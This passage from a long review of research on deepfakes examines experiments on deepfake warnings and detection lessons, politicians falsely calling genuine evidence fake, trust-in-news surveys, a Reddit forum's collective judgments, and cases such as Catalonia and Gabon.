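Under the model, trust should fall most in outlets that do least to check their material, and the results partly fit this. Trust fell by about 0.05 points for Instagram and the tabloid *Bild*, compared with about 0.02 for *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and for the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF. It fell by only 0.02 for TikTok, but these readers had already rated TikTok at about 0.26 out of 3 on average, so trust in it could hardly fall much further.

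This is good evidence that wariness about AI doesn't have to drive readers away from a newspaper they already trust. It is much weaker evidence about people who don't trust any newspaper, because about 94 per cent of the participants were subscribers. The newspaper had also given them the quiz, so some may have rewarded it for being helpful. The experiment didn't test whether participants believed genuine photographs they saw afterwards. A reader may visit a newspaper more often because she has become less willing to believe anything she sees elsewhere, including true reports.

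The AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes a larger trial by the same team with about 150,000 subscribers. One group received an article and a quiz that taught them how to spot deepfake videos, a second received an unrelated article, and a third received nothing. The main outcomes were again browsing and subscriptions, which would not show whether the lesson made people doubt genuine videos.

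### Lessons in spotting fakes

Warning people that fakes exist doesn't help them recognise one. Lessons could do better, because they can improve people's ability to tell real from fake (d′) as well as change their tendency to call content fake (c). But some lessons have also made people more suspicious of real images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which Chen and colleagues taught people to recognise synthetic faces. The lessons raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Other researchers found the same side effect, even in people who were exceptionally good at recognising faces.

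Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested whether a short lesson could avoid it. They recruited 1,200 Americans and gave them one of five lessons or none:

- Five written tips about common errors in fake images, such as impossible shadows.
- The same tips, each with an example picture.
- A game in which people clicked on the errors against the clock.
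- Ten practice images, half of them real, with feedback after each answer.
- A short explanation of how image generators work.

Everyone then judged 15 images, 10 of them fake. The control group caught 61 per cent of the fakes, while those given written tips caught 69 per cent and those given tips with pictures caught 74 per cent. The other three lessons made no significant difference. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons improved detection "while maintaining trust in real images".

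The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than for the first. The researchers had decided to treat a change of less than five percentage points in accuracy on real images as negligible, but the results were too uncertain to show that any lesson's effect was that small. After the tips with pictures, people recognised 80 per cent of the real images, compared with 84 per cent in the control group. The data were compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9.

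This lesson did better in a second study with 600 new recruits, raising accuracy on fakes by nearly 13 points and leaving accuracy on real images almost unchanged. The game also improved detection of fakes this time, but it significantly lowered accuracy on real images, from 83 to 75 per cent.

Whether a lesson reduces errors overall depends, as with a warning, on how common fakes are.

| Lesson | Change in accuracy on fakes | Change in accuracy on real images | Share of fakes above which the lesson reduces errors |
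|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, synthetic faces | about +20 points | −5 points | 20% |
| Geissler and colleagues, written tips, first study | +7.5 | −1.0 | 12% |
| Written tips, second study | +11.3 | −5.6 | 33% |
| Tips with pictures, first study | +13.0 | −4.0 | 23% |
| Tips with pictures, second study | +12.6 | −0.2 | 2% |
| Game, first study | +4.4 | −2.6 | 37% |
| Game, second study | +9.2 | −8.5 | 48% |

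*The last column follows from the two before it, and assumes that people would respond to images elsewhere as they did in the test.*

The second study's results suggest that the tips with pictures would reduce errors on a site where 5 per cent of images are fake, but the first study's results suggest that they would increase errors. Neither study was large enough to settle which is right.

Geissler and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier lessons made people more suspicious. Participants in an experiment by Guo and colleagues judged news headlines together with images, so their existing beliefs about the news could affect their answers. Chen and colleagues used only faces and repeated the same kind of instruction, which may have taught people to answer "synthetic" more often. Chen and colleagues, however, suspected the cause was a lack of real images in the training.

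That last explanation is plausible, because someone who has studied only fakes may take any oddity in an image as proof that it is fake. But it can't be the full explanation, because Geissler and colleagues' tips with pictures also used only fake examples, and in the second study they did almost no harm. The lesson with feedback included real images and left accuracy on them unchanged, but it didn't help people catch fakes either.

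Kamali and colleagues tried a longer lesson, in which an expert spent 30 minutes showing 32 American intelligence analysts 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones that also had flaws. Half of the analysts judged one set of images before the lesson and another set after it, while the other half judged the sets in the opposite order. The paper's main claim is that accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, but that figure is the difference between the two groups' gains. Both groups took the lesson, so its effect cancels out, and the figure instead measures twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

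On the same images, analysts scored about 3 points higher after the lesson when the image was real and 8 points higher when it was AI-generated. These figures follow from the paper's regression results and are consistent with the increase in d′ it reports. With only 32 analysts, the 3-point gain could easily be chance. The experiment is encouraging evidence that a lesson can improve detection without making people doubt real images, but it doesn't show that people became better at recognising real ones.

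The benefits of a lesson may also fade. Two weeks after Geissler and colleagues' first study, none of the groups that had received a lesson caught significantly more fakes than the control group. In the second study, only the group that had seen the tips with pictures still did. The tips also go out of date as image generators improve. One tip told people to look for extra fingers, the sign that misled viewers of Netanyahu's briefing.

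## Experiments on politicians who call genuine evidence fake

A politician who responds to a scandal by saying that anything can be faked these days is in effect warning voters about fakes, but unlike a researcher or a newspaper, he stands to gain if they heed the warning. Schiff and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from this tactic, in five preregistered surveys of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

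### Two kinds of denial

Participants first learned of a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The scandals involved four politicians: the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. In two of the studies, some participants watched a subtitled clip of about ten seconds. Everyone else read a report quoting the same words.

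Participants then read either a response that the researchers had written for the politician or no response. In one kind of denial, which Schiff and colleagues call informational uncertainty, the politician suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more. The researchers drew on statements such as Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's "You can forge anything these days". In the other, oppositional rallying, the politician blamed the story on enemies, as an American mayor had done when recordings of him surfaced. Schiff and colleagues expected the first kind to work best on independents, who had no party loyalty to guide them, and the second on members of the politician's own party.

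The main outcome was an index of four questions about whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the gain on this index, in standard deviations, compared with politicians who stayed silent.

| | Text, uncertainty | Text, rallying | Video, uncertainty | Video, rallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | not significant | not significant |
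| Study 4, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | not significant | 0.14 |
| All four studies with a silent control group | 0.17 | 0.21 | – | – |

Both denials reduced opposition to the politician when the report was written. In Study 1, 44 per cent of people who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a denial.

Both kinds of denial also appealed to people outside their intended audience. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party, even though it had in effect insulted that party's members. However, the index counts a move from strong to mild opposition as a gain, even if it wins no votes. The full breakdown of answers in Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* shows that, in Study 4, a denial cut the share of opposing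 partisans who strongly rejected a politician from 72 per cent to between 55 and 59 per cent. But only 4 to 6 per cent of them would support him, up from 3 per cent. In his own party, the share who would support him rose from 23 per cent to 40 per cent after the uncertainty denial and 36 per cent after rallying. The gains that could matter in an election therefore came mainly from his own party.

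### Denials of a video

Schiff and colleagues had predicted that denials would work less well against video than against text, but they had not predicted that both kinds would fail completely against video, as happened in Study 1. The difference between text and video in that study was only just statistically significant for each kind of denial. In Study 4, which repeated Study 1 exactly with more people, rallying did work against video, and its effect was not significantly smaller than against text.

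The supporting material repeats the Study 4 analysis without the question about donations. In that version, rallying gained 0.15 against video and uncertainty gained 0.06, each with a margin of error of about 0.10. The difference could be chance, and uncertainty may have helped a little too, so the results don't establish that only one kind of denial works against video. They show fairly well that a denial gains less against video than against text, but not that it gains nothing.

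The medium may not explain the whole difference, because the denials also differed. The politician had only to say that a written report was false, but he had to say that a clip was a deepfake, which implies that somebody made the effort to fake it. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people may have found the deepfake claim less plausible.

### Whether the denial has to be believed

Belief in the scandal did not change significantly in Studies 1, 2 and 4, even though the obvious explanation for the gain is that voters came to doubt that the politician had made the remark. But the researchers had asked participants whether they believed "the story about the politician", and some who had just read a denial may have thought this meant the politician's own story. In Study 2, people who believed the denial were no less likely than others to say they believed the scandal, which makes sense only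 if many of them misunderstood a question or answered carelessly.

Study 5 instead quoted the remark and asked whether the politician had made it. Of those who read no denial, 44 per cent agreed that he had, compared with 36 per cent of those who read the uncertainty denial and 35 per cent of those who read the rallying one. The denials mostly made people unsure rather than convinced of his innocence. This question was clearer, so its result deserves more weight than the three earlier ones, but it comes from one study and only from text.

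Even without a denial, only 44 per cent of participants accepted a true written report. The politician was therefore adding to existing doubt, and a denial should have the most effect when people already have doubts.

Some voters may also reward a denial they don't believe. A politician who responds forcefully can seem strong, or seem to share those voters' dislike of the press. Participants' accounts suggest that belief matters more, though people are not always good at explaining their own opinions. In Study 2, 42 per cent of those who believed the denial said it had affected their support, compared with 8 per cent of those who did not believe it.

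Trust in the media did not fall in any of the four studies that compared a denial with silence. A single false denial therefore seems to help the liar without measurably reducing trust in the media. However, trust had little room to fall, since only 23 to 33 per cent of people in the control groups trusted the media. Participants also did not see politicians deny one scandal after another, as newspaper readers may.

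### Apologies, plain denials and fact-checks

Comparing a denial with silence is a weak test, because any response might be better than none. In Study 3, 2,996 people read about a scandal and then an apology, a plain denial, or a denial that invoked uncertainty about what is true. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the uncertainty denial than after the apology. It was 0.05 higher after the plain denial than after the apology, but neither that difference nor the difference between the two denials was significant.

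Chesney and Citron argue that liars benefit more when people know that evidence can be faked. The best test of this is whether calling evidence fake works better than simply denying the act. In this experiment the advantage was 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's liars may gain no more than earlier ones did. They add that plain denials may also have become more effective now that people are used to false news, a change their experiment could not detect.

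Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty denial than after the apology, but the denial had no effect compared with silence. This probably means that apologies raise trust. A politician who admits to the remark confirms that journalists reported it accurately.

Fact-checks may cancel the support a politician gains by calling genuine evidence fake. In Study 2, some participants read the uncertainty denial and then a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, which said it had found evidence that the politician did make the comments. Their support for him was no higher than if he had stayed silent. But the denial alone had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that study, which was not quite statistically significant, so the fact-check had little to remove. Participants also read the fact-check last, and the politicians had left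 office. A sitting politician would respond to the fact-check, and many of his supporters would never see it. Fewer than 2 per cent of participants clicked on the links about spotting false news that the researchers offered at the end.

### Two politicians accused of being drunk

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that denials fail against video. In early 2024 they showed German participants a genuine clip of an American politician slurring and pausing during a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic member of the Connecticut House. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or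 used the uncertainty strategy, saying that the video was a deepfake.

The analysis covered 182 people, mostly students, with an average age of 30. They rated the politician's leadership ability and how far they thought the video had been "technically manipulated", both on a scale from 1 to 7. On the manipulation question, 4 meant undecided.

| | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
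| Phelan, leadership | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Comey, leadership | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Phelan, video manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Comey, video manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The advantage in leadership averaged 1.22 points, roughly one standard deviation. That is about ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found for text, and far too large to be explained by chance, even in a sample this small. Trust in the media again did not differ significantly between the groups.

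The deepfake claim made people more suspicious of genuine footage, by 0.94 points. Grohmann and colleagues estimated how much of the 1.22-point leadership advantage came through this suspicion. People who rated the video one point more manipulated rated the politician's leadership 0.22 points higher, so suspicion accounted for only about 0.20 points (0.94 × 0.22), or about a sixth of the advantage.

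Much of the rest may be a penalty for apologising. A slurred speech doesn't prove that somebody was drunk, because the speaker could be ill or exhausted. An apology implies that the accusation is true, which the video alone doesn't show. Schiff and colleagues' clips were different because the offence was in the words themselves, which viewers had already heard. If the German participants rated the politicians lower for confessing, claiming the video was a deepfake would work better than apologising, even if it worked no better than staying silent.

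The leadership scale probably contributed as well, because it measured decisiveness and capacity for strong leadership along with competence and reliability. A flat denial sounds more decisive than an apology, whether or not it is true. Someone could also give a politician a high score for toughness without wanting to vote for them.

The figure of one sixth is uncertain. A single question about manipulation measures disbelief only roughly, and a rough measure would usually make this route look smaller than it is. But the researchers did not assign disbelief at random. Some participants may have formed a good opinion of the politician first and then believed the video less, in which case even the 0.20 is too high.

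### A false accusation from someone else

People other than the accused also call genuine recordings fake, often to hurt the speaker. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested the effect of such a claim on 788 Dutch adults, who watched a genuine video of the European commissioner Frans Timmermans promoting the Green Deal, the European Union's climate programme. Some participants then read an invented fact-check, others read one three days later, and a final group read none. One version of the fact-check said that the video contained inaccurate claims. The other said that it was a deepfake, in which AI made Timmermans say things he had never said, and blamed the "climate lobby".

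Both accusations made the video seem less credible. In a pilot test with 108 people, its credibility rating was 4.37 out of 7 with no accusation and about 3.8 with either one. Ratings also fell in the main experiment, although its groups were not perfectly matched. Two groups that had seen the same material by that point gave significantly different ratings, and the group that saw the deepfake accusation rated the video significantly lower than only two of the three groups that had seen no accusation.

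Participants found the claim that the video was a deepfake less believable than the claim that it contained errors, but both did about equal damage. An accusation may work simply by making people question the video, as truth-default theory would predict. The damage lasted at least three days. Hoes and colleagues' general warnings lost their effect within a week. The effect of an accusation against a particular video might last longer, but three days is too short to tell.

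Credibility fell more among people who thought climate change was urgent, and who were therefore likely to agree with Timmermans. If people simply used accusations as an excuse to reject what they disliked, it should have fallen more among those who disagreed with him. They may have given the video little credit to begin with.

The forged fact-check made the video less credible but did not change support for the Green Deal. In most of Schiff and colleagues' studies, by contrast, politicians who lied gained support without clearly changing what people believed. Opinions about climate policy rest on much more than one speech, but participants may judge a half-forgotten politician largely by the scandal they have just read about.

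### Why the results on video differ

The American and German experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. Both results could be right if apologizing for being drunk harms a politician more than saying nothing. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology because it was the usual response to damning footage before deepfakes existed, and they suggest that future studies add a group in which the politician says nothing. The lack of such a group seems to be the most important difference between the studies, but it can't easily explain why German participants who saw the deepfake claim also thought the video more manipulated, unless the apology had reassured the others that it was genuine.

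The date of the study may also matter. In Study 1, 22 per cent of participants had not heard of deepfakes, compared with only 8 per cent in Study 4. Darapaneni and colleagues expect denials to become more credible as people come to believe that fabrication is common, and by early 2024 convincing AI images were widespread. But Study 4 also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was strong, and used a different survey platform, so any of these differences could explain its one success against video. An exploratory result provides weak evidence against the date explanation, because among members of the opposing party, rallying worked better on people who knew less about deepfakes.

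Grohmann and colleagues suggest familiarity as another reason. Participants in the American studies found half of the clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. Someone who remembers the original news coverage also has evidence beyond the clip. This may explain why the German participants, who had not seen their clips before, were easier to persuade. Familiarity explains less well why denials worked better against text than against video in the American studies, because the written reports described the same scandals. It could explain this only if people recognised the footage more readily than the words.

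The samples differed in what they had at stake. The German participants could not vote for either politician and probably had no loyalty to either party. In experiments that WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* dates to autumn 2020, Barari and colleagues found that partisans tend to judge a scandal by whom it embarrasses. A lack of loyalty could make people more open to a denial, or just less interested in whether it was true. The German participants were also watching a foreign politician speak in English, so they may have been less sure how the politician normally sounded.

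The Dutch experiment suggests that the accuser's identity also matters. In Hameleers and Marquart's study, the accusation appeared to come from an independent fact-checker, which viewers have good reason to take more seriously than a self-interested denial from the politician in the video. They submitted their paper in November 2022, the same month as Schiff and colleagues' Study 4, so doubts about genuine video predate the AI tools of 2024.

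All of these experiments are old relative to the technology. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity checks. That figure covers only suspicious material, but American voters would have seen little of this kind of content in 2021. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, describes AI-generated campaign advertisements spreading before the American midterms. Voters who have just seen several of these may find the claim "that video is a deepfake" much easier to believe than participants did in 2021, but experiments from 2021 can't test this.

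### An experiment that could settle it

The simplest useful experiment would show all participants the same genuine, unfamiliar video of a politician they could vote for. Each participant would then read an apology, a plain denial, a claim that the video was a deepfake, or nothing more. The plain denial and the deepfake claim would be equally firm. The researchers would ask separately whether the recording was genuine, whether the event happened, how strong a leader the politician seemed and whether participants would vote for him.

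| Result for votes | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The deepfake claim does no better than silence, and the apology does worse | The German result was mostly a penalty for confessing |
| Both denials beat silence by the same amount | Lying pays, but deepfakes add nothing to it |
| The deepfake claim beats silence and the plain denial | Deepfakes give liars an extra benefit, as Chesney and Citron argued |

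Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of four groups, or some 6,300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The German experiment had about 90 in each group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more. Adding the same four groups for a written report would show whether denials still work less well against video than against text. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between those two effects would take about twice as many people per group.

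Researchers could test whether familiarity explains the results by repeating the experiment with two clips, one widely known and one little known. They could test whether the date explains them by repeating it every year or two with the same clips and recruitment method. They could also show half of the participants a reporter's reply, of the kind a real politician would face, and survey everyone again some weeks later to see whether the gain lasts.

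The researchers should also include deepfakes of politicians who did nothing wrong. Schiff and colleagues point out that if voters disbelieve everyone who says "that's a deepfake", innocent politicians will struggle to defend themselves against actual deepfakes. Ideally, voters would believe true denials more often than false ones. If every politician in an experiment is lying, researchers can't tell whether voters who reject the denials are recognizing false ones or are generally reluctant to believe politicians.

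## Surveys of trust and suspicion

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions to a few items within minutes or days. They would miss a slow loss of trust over several years, but surveys that repeat the same question every year should eventually detect it.

### Trust in news since 2015

Each year the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford asks people in dozens of countries whether they trust most news most of the time. In its *Overview and key findings 2025 Digital News Report* (2025), an average of 40 per cent across markets said they did, a figure that had not changed for three years.

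Trust in news is lower than it was a decade ago, but most of the loss seems to have come before synthetic media became common. Since 2015, trust has fallen by 16 percentage points in the UK and 15 in Germany. It rose briefly at the start of the COVID pandemic and has been largely stable since, whereas ChatGPT and the first popular image generators appeared only in 2022. The Reuters Institute links the British and German declines to increasingly divided politics, which often drew in the media. In Finland, where 67 per cent of people trust the news, and in Norway, trust has held steady or risen since the pandemic, although the same AI tools are available there.

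Worry has grown a little while trust stayed level. In 2025, 58 per cent of respondents worried about what was real and what was fake in online news, 4 points more than in 2022. Nor do places with more worry always have less trust. Worry was highest in Africa and the United States, at 73 per cent in each, yet 68 per cent of Nigerian respondents and 65 per cent of Kenyan ones trusted the news. (Both samples were more educated than the population as a whole, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others.)

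Worry about fakes extends beyond AI. When the researchers asked who posed the biggest threat of misleading people, respondents in many countries named national politicians, and 32 per cent of the whole sample named journalists. Earlier research that the Institute cites found that people who complain of fake news often mean news they disagree with or consider biased.

### What a flat or falling trend could prove

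The steady average is good evidence that trust in news had not collapsed by 2025, but much weaker evidence against a small effect. After the German newspaper's AI quiz, trust fell by between 0.05 and 0.1 standard deviations. If everyone's trust fell permanently by 0.05 standard deviations, the share who trust most news would go from 40 per cent to about 38. Two surveys of 2,000 people each can differ by 3 points through chance alone, so researchers could easily miss such a drop in any one country. An average over many countries is more precise, but something else might have raised trust by two points in the same years and hidden the loss.

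The question may also fail to measure the kind of distrust that matters here, since a viewer could dismiss every clip from an unknown account and still trust most news. The 2025 survey was also too early to measure the effect of the cheap, realistic video of 2026.

A steep fall after 2022 would have been just as hard to interpret. AI contributed little to the 16-point drop in British trust, so falls of that size can have other causes. To attribute a fall to synthetic media, researchers would need a comparison. Suppose trust in two countries had moved in parallel for years, and then one of them held an election full of deepfakes. If trust fell by 5 points there and by 1 point in the other country, the deepfakes might account for the 4-point difference. That assumes nothing else lowered trust in the first country, and an election full of deepfakes is likely to be bitter in other ways too.

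### Where people turn when in doubt

The 2025 survey also asked people what they would usually do if they decided to check something in online news that might be false. The table gives the main answers from the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*.

| Where people would check | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| News outlets they trust | 38% |
| Official sources, such as government websites | 35% |
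| Search engines | 33% |
| Fact-checking websites | 25% |
| Social media | 14% |
| Don't know | 13% |

*Respondents could give more than one answer.*

These answers roughly follow Harris's advice to judge footage by who is showing it. Including people who would use a search engine or social media to look for traditional news outlets, 43 per cent would rely on publishers. People with little formal education were much less likely to name news outlets, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers. A fifth of respondents couldn't say where they stood politically, and 29 per cent of that group had no idea how they would check.

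Which outlets people trust also affects whether they can agree. In the UK, Germany and Japan, most people on both the left and the right would turn to the public broadcaster. In the United States, left-leaning respondents named CNN and right-leaning ones named Fox News. This matters for Hyska's argument about common knowledge because a British viewer can reasonably expect her neighbours to check a disputed clip with the BBC, while two American neighbours with different politics may both check carefully and reach different conclusions.

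Checking official sources doesn't help when the officials are a party to the dispute. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports that after the missile strike on the school in Minab, President Trump suggested at first that the missile might have been another country's, while Iran released video as evidence that it was American.

Respondents probably overstate how often and how thoroughly they check, as the Institute acknowledges. The question also covers only cases where somebody already has a doubt and has decided to act on it, which seldom happens while people are scrolling.

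### People who think they have seen many deepfakes

Other researchers have compared individuals to look for a link between deepfakes and distrust. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025), in *Social Science Computer Review*, relates people's perceived exposure to deepfakes to media cynicism, a general tendency to think badly of the media. As its title indicates, it also considers people's confidence in their own abilities and their willingness to admit that they might be wrong. It builds on earlier findings that encountering deepfakes leaves people uncertain and mistrustful.

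Correlations with perceived exposure to deepfakes are hard to interpret because people do not notice the deepfakes that fool them. They can report only how many items they took to be fake, and that number depends heavily on how suspicious they already were.

For example, the table shows how many deepfakes the viewer from the earlier discussion of response bias would think she had seen, based on her answers before the warning (trusting) and after it (suspicious).

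| | Actual fakes in 1,000 items | Items she takes to be fake |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 210 |
| Trusting, with twice as many fakes | 100 | 220 |
| Suspicious | 50 | about 380 |

Doubling the number of fakes in a respondent's feed hardly changes how many she reports seeing, while becoming more suspicious nearly doubles it. If cynical people report seeing more deepfakes, the most likely reason may be that they mistake authentic media for fakes. Exposure could still cause some of their cynicism, and a third factor, such as spending hours a day on political social media, could increase both.

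Surveying the same people repeatedly would help. Researchers could check whether, among people who were equally cynical in January, those who reported seeing more deepfakes then were more cynical by June. They could also check whether, among people who reported the same number in January, those who were more cynical then reported more in June. If only the second pattern appeared, cynicism would be driving the reports. These surveys would still measure reported exposure, however. To measure actual exposure, researchers would need a record of what appeared on people's screens and someone to establish which items were synthetic.

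### How much of what people see is synthetic

That record would also supply the actual share of fakes, which the probability calculations lacked. Existing estimates measure different things. In October 2026, CBS News reported an estimate by Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. "Fake" is broader than "synthetic", since it could also cover a staged scene or an old video with a false caption.

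Counts exist for narrower collections, including the material Full Fact checks and posts on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members try to work out whether pictures, videos and audio clips are real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) reports that 139 of the 329 quiz posts with a known answer were AI-generated.

| Source | Share | What it is a share of | How they reached it |
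|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | Half "fake" | Widely viewed internet content | Expert's estimate |
| Full Fact | Nearly a quarter AI-generated | Material that fact-checkers chose to examine | Count of the charity's own work |
| Elmas | 42% AI-generated | Quiz posts on a forum about AI fakes | Answers from the people who posted them |

None of these figures measures the share of synthetic items in an ordinary person's feed. Fact-checkers pick material because it looks doubtful, and forum members pick it because it is hard to judge, so both collections should contain a higher share of fakes than most people see. Farid's figure covers the content that attracts the largest audiences, which may be very different from family videos or the evening news.

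A viewer who hears the estimate and wrongly takes "half" to be the share of fakes among the clips she sees will doubt genuine ones far more than she should, as in the earlier probability example.

### Judging together on Reddit

The forum also provides rare evidence of how people judge real posts outside an experiment. Members submit either items they are unsure about or quiz items whose answer they know. The rules forbid revealing quiz answers in the comments. After 12 hours, a bot scores how strongly the commenters lean towards "AI", and it publishes the right answer once the submitter has supplied it privately. Elmas compared these scores with the right answers for 285 quiz posts from about a year of activity beginning in May 2025.

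The forum's overall verdict was right 72.3 per cent of the time. It identified 95 of the 119 AI-generated items but called 55 of the 166 genuine ones (33 per cent) AI. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 1.27 and c was 0.20, a stronger lean towards "fake" than in any of the sorting tests described earlier. The forum rejected genuine photographs (32 per cent) and genuine videos (35 per cent) at about the same rate, although there were only 23 genuine videos.

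The odds that the forum would call a genuine item AI also rose over time, by about 16 per cent a month, or roughly fivefold over eleven months. Meanwhile, the forum seems to have got better at catching AI-generated items, though that trend fell just short of statistical significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not change significantly, despite a statement in the paper's introduction that it declined. This looks like a shift in response bias, with the forum becoming more inclined to call any item AI. Elmas suggests that people have come to expect more AI content because there is more of it.

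Part of the trend could have come from the genuine items becoming harder to judge. Members who post a real photograph as a quiz presumably choose one that looks artificial, and they may have become better at finding such photographs. This would not explain why the forum also seemed to catch more AI items, unless those became easier to spot, which is unlikely because generators were improving so fast. Because members select misleading photographs, the figure of one genuine item in three is far too high for ordinary photographs. Submitters also supplied answers for only 37 per cent of quiz posts. In addition, people who join a forum called RealOrAI have already left the truth default before they open a post.

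A majority vote can correct individual mistakes, but only if most people are right to begin with. When a genuine photograph looks artificial to most viewers, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single viewer. Elmas found some sign of this among comments that gave reasons. On 20 posts with three such comments, the majority was wrong 11 times, and 9 of those errors were genuine items called AI. On 27 posts with four or more, the majority was right 85 per cent of the time, though these numbers are too small to establish that a fourth opinion makes the difference.

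The type of evidence members examined may matter more than the number of members. Elmas used language models to sort 10,745 comments by the reasons they gave. About 70 per cent cited something visible or audible, such as blurring, a shadow or a voice. Commenters who cited anatomy, including hands and fingers, concluded "AI" two times out of three. Only 4 per cent of comments came from people who had traced the item to its source, for example with a reverse image search, and those commenters concluded "AI" less than a third of the time.

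The bot's summaries of whole discussions mentioned sources much more often, in 21 per cent of cases. Part of the difference arises because a summary covers many comments and only one of them has to mention a source. The 4 per cent may also be too low, since Elmas kept only comments that joined a verdict to a reason with a word such as "because", which would leave out anyone who posted only a link to the original. But Elmas's explanation that one member finds where a picture came from and the rest of the forum accepts the answer is also plausible.

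## Cases in which genuine material was called fake, and who gained

Unlike members of the Reddit forum, politicians, prosecutors and governments sometimes gain by calling a real photograph fake, and their claims can reach far more people than a forum vote.

### Using some fakes to discredit the rest

On 1 October 2017 Spanish police moved in on polling stations in Catalonia to stop an independence referendum that the government considered illegal. Three weeks later the foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, told the BBC that "many of those pictures" of police violence "have been proven to be fake pictures". When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of them, he reduced the claim to "some".

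The Spanish minister was right that some images of police violence in Catalonia were fake. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2017) traced one video of a police charge to a general strike in 2012. Somebody had also pasted a huge Catalan flag into a real photograph from voting day. That picture got more than 12,600 retweets, while the fact-checkers' correction got about 3,700. But many of the most dramatic images were authentic, including shots of bleeding voters that other witnesses or news agencies had recorded separately. Catalan News' *Police violence in Catalonia is 'fake news', says Spanish minister* (2017) reports the Catalan government's count of 1,066 people who sought medical care.

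Dastis therefore said little that was false. He took a fact about social media as a whole and invited viewers to apply it to pictures that reporters had already checked. Nobody measured whether this changed any minds, but it did let him spend part of an interview about police violence talking about photographs instead. In November he was still denying that the force had been excessive, and he admitted that he had not read Human Rights Watch's report on it, according to Catalan News' *October 1 police violence not “excessive” despite 1,000 injured, Spanish minister says* (2017). None of this required AI, since the fakes were mostly old pictures with new captions.

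President Emmanuel Macron's remarks about the French riots of October 2026 are a similar but weaker case. Four days after the worst night, he accused foreign politicians of exploiting the unrest and said that AI-generated images had shown events that never happened in France. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), cites an Associated Press report that he did not identify the images or explain how anyone knew they were false. *Le Monde* had found livestreams of real violence and looting alongside apparently synthetic pictures, such as one of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped. If Macron meant only pictures like that one, he was right. He did not call any particular genuine recording fake, so his remarks were not a false denial, but because he gave no specifics, nobody could check them.

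### Leaders who had to prove they were well

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, went abroad for medical treatment in October 2018 and did not appear in public for months. In December his vice president announced that he had suffered a stroke. On New Year's Eve the government released a video address in which his face looked stiff and he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against him for president, called the video a deepfake.

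Experts could not settle the matter at the time. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that Hany Farid thought something looked wrong, while the detection firm Deeptrace Labs thought the video was probably not a deepfake, though neither was certain. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who believed the government was hiding the president's condition, still thought the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain his speech. Later forensic analysis found no sign of a deepfake, according to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, which attributes his appearance to poor health, make-up and cosmetic surgery. The video was therefore very likely genuine, though nobody has proved it.

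A week after the broadcast, soldiers seized the state radio station and announced that they were taking power. The coup failed within hours and its leader was arrested. Brookings lists a military coup among the things people have used deepfakes for, probably with Gabon in mind, but that is wrong if the video was real. DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) reports that the soldiers said the speech had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to rule. The accusation of fakery may not have mattered much, because a genuine video of a man visibly weakened by a stroke would raise the same doubts.

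People also had good reason to suspect the government. It had released almost no information for months, and under the constitution a finding that Bongo was unfit would have led to an election within 60 days. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* reports that the authorities also censored local news sites that questioned his health. Viewers who expected the government to deceive them could distrust its video without knowing much about AI.

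In May 2023, there were rumours that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of Sudan's paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, was dead. When his Twitter account posted an audio message, people speculated that AI had made it. Forensic analysts judged it very likely authentic.

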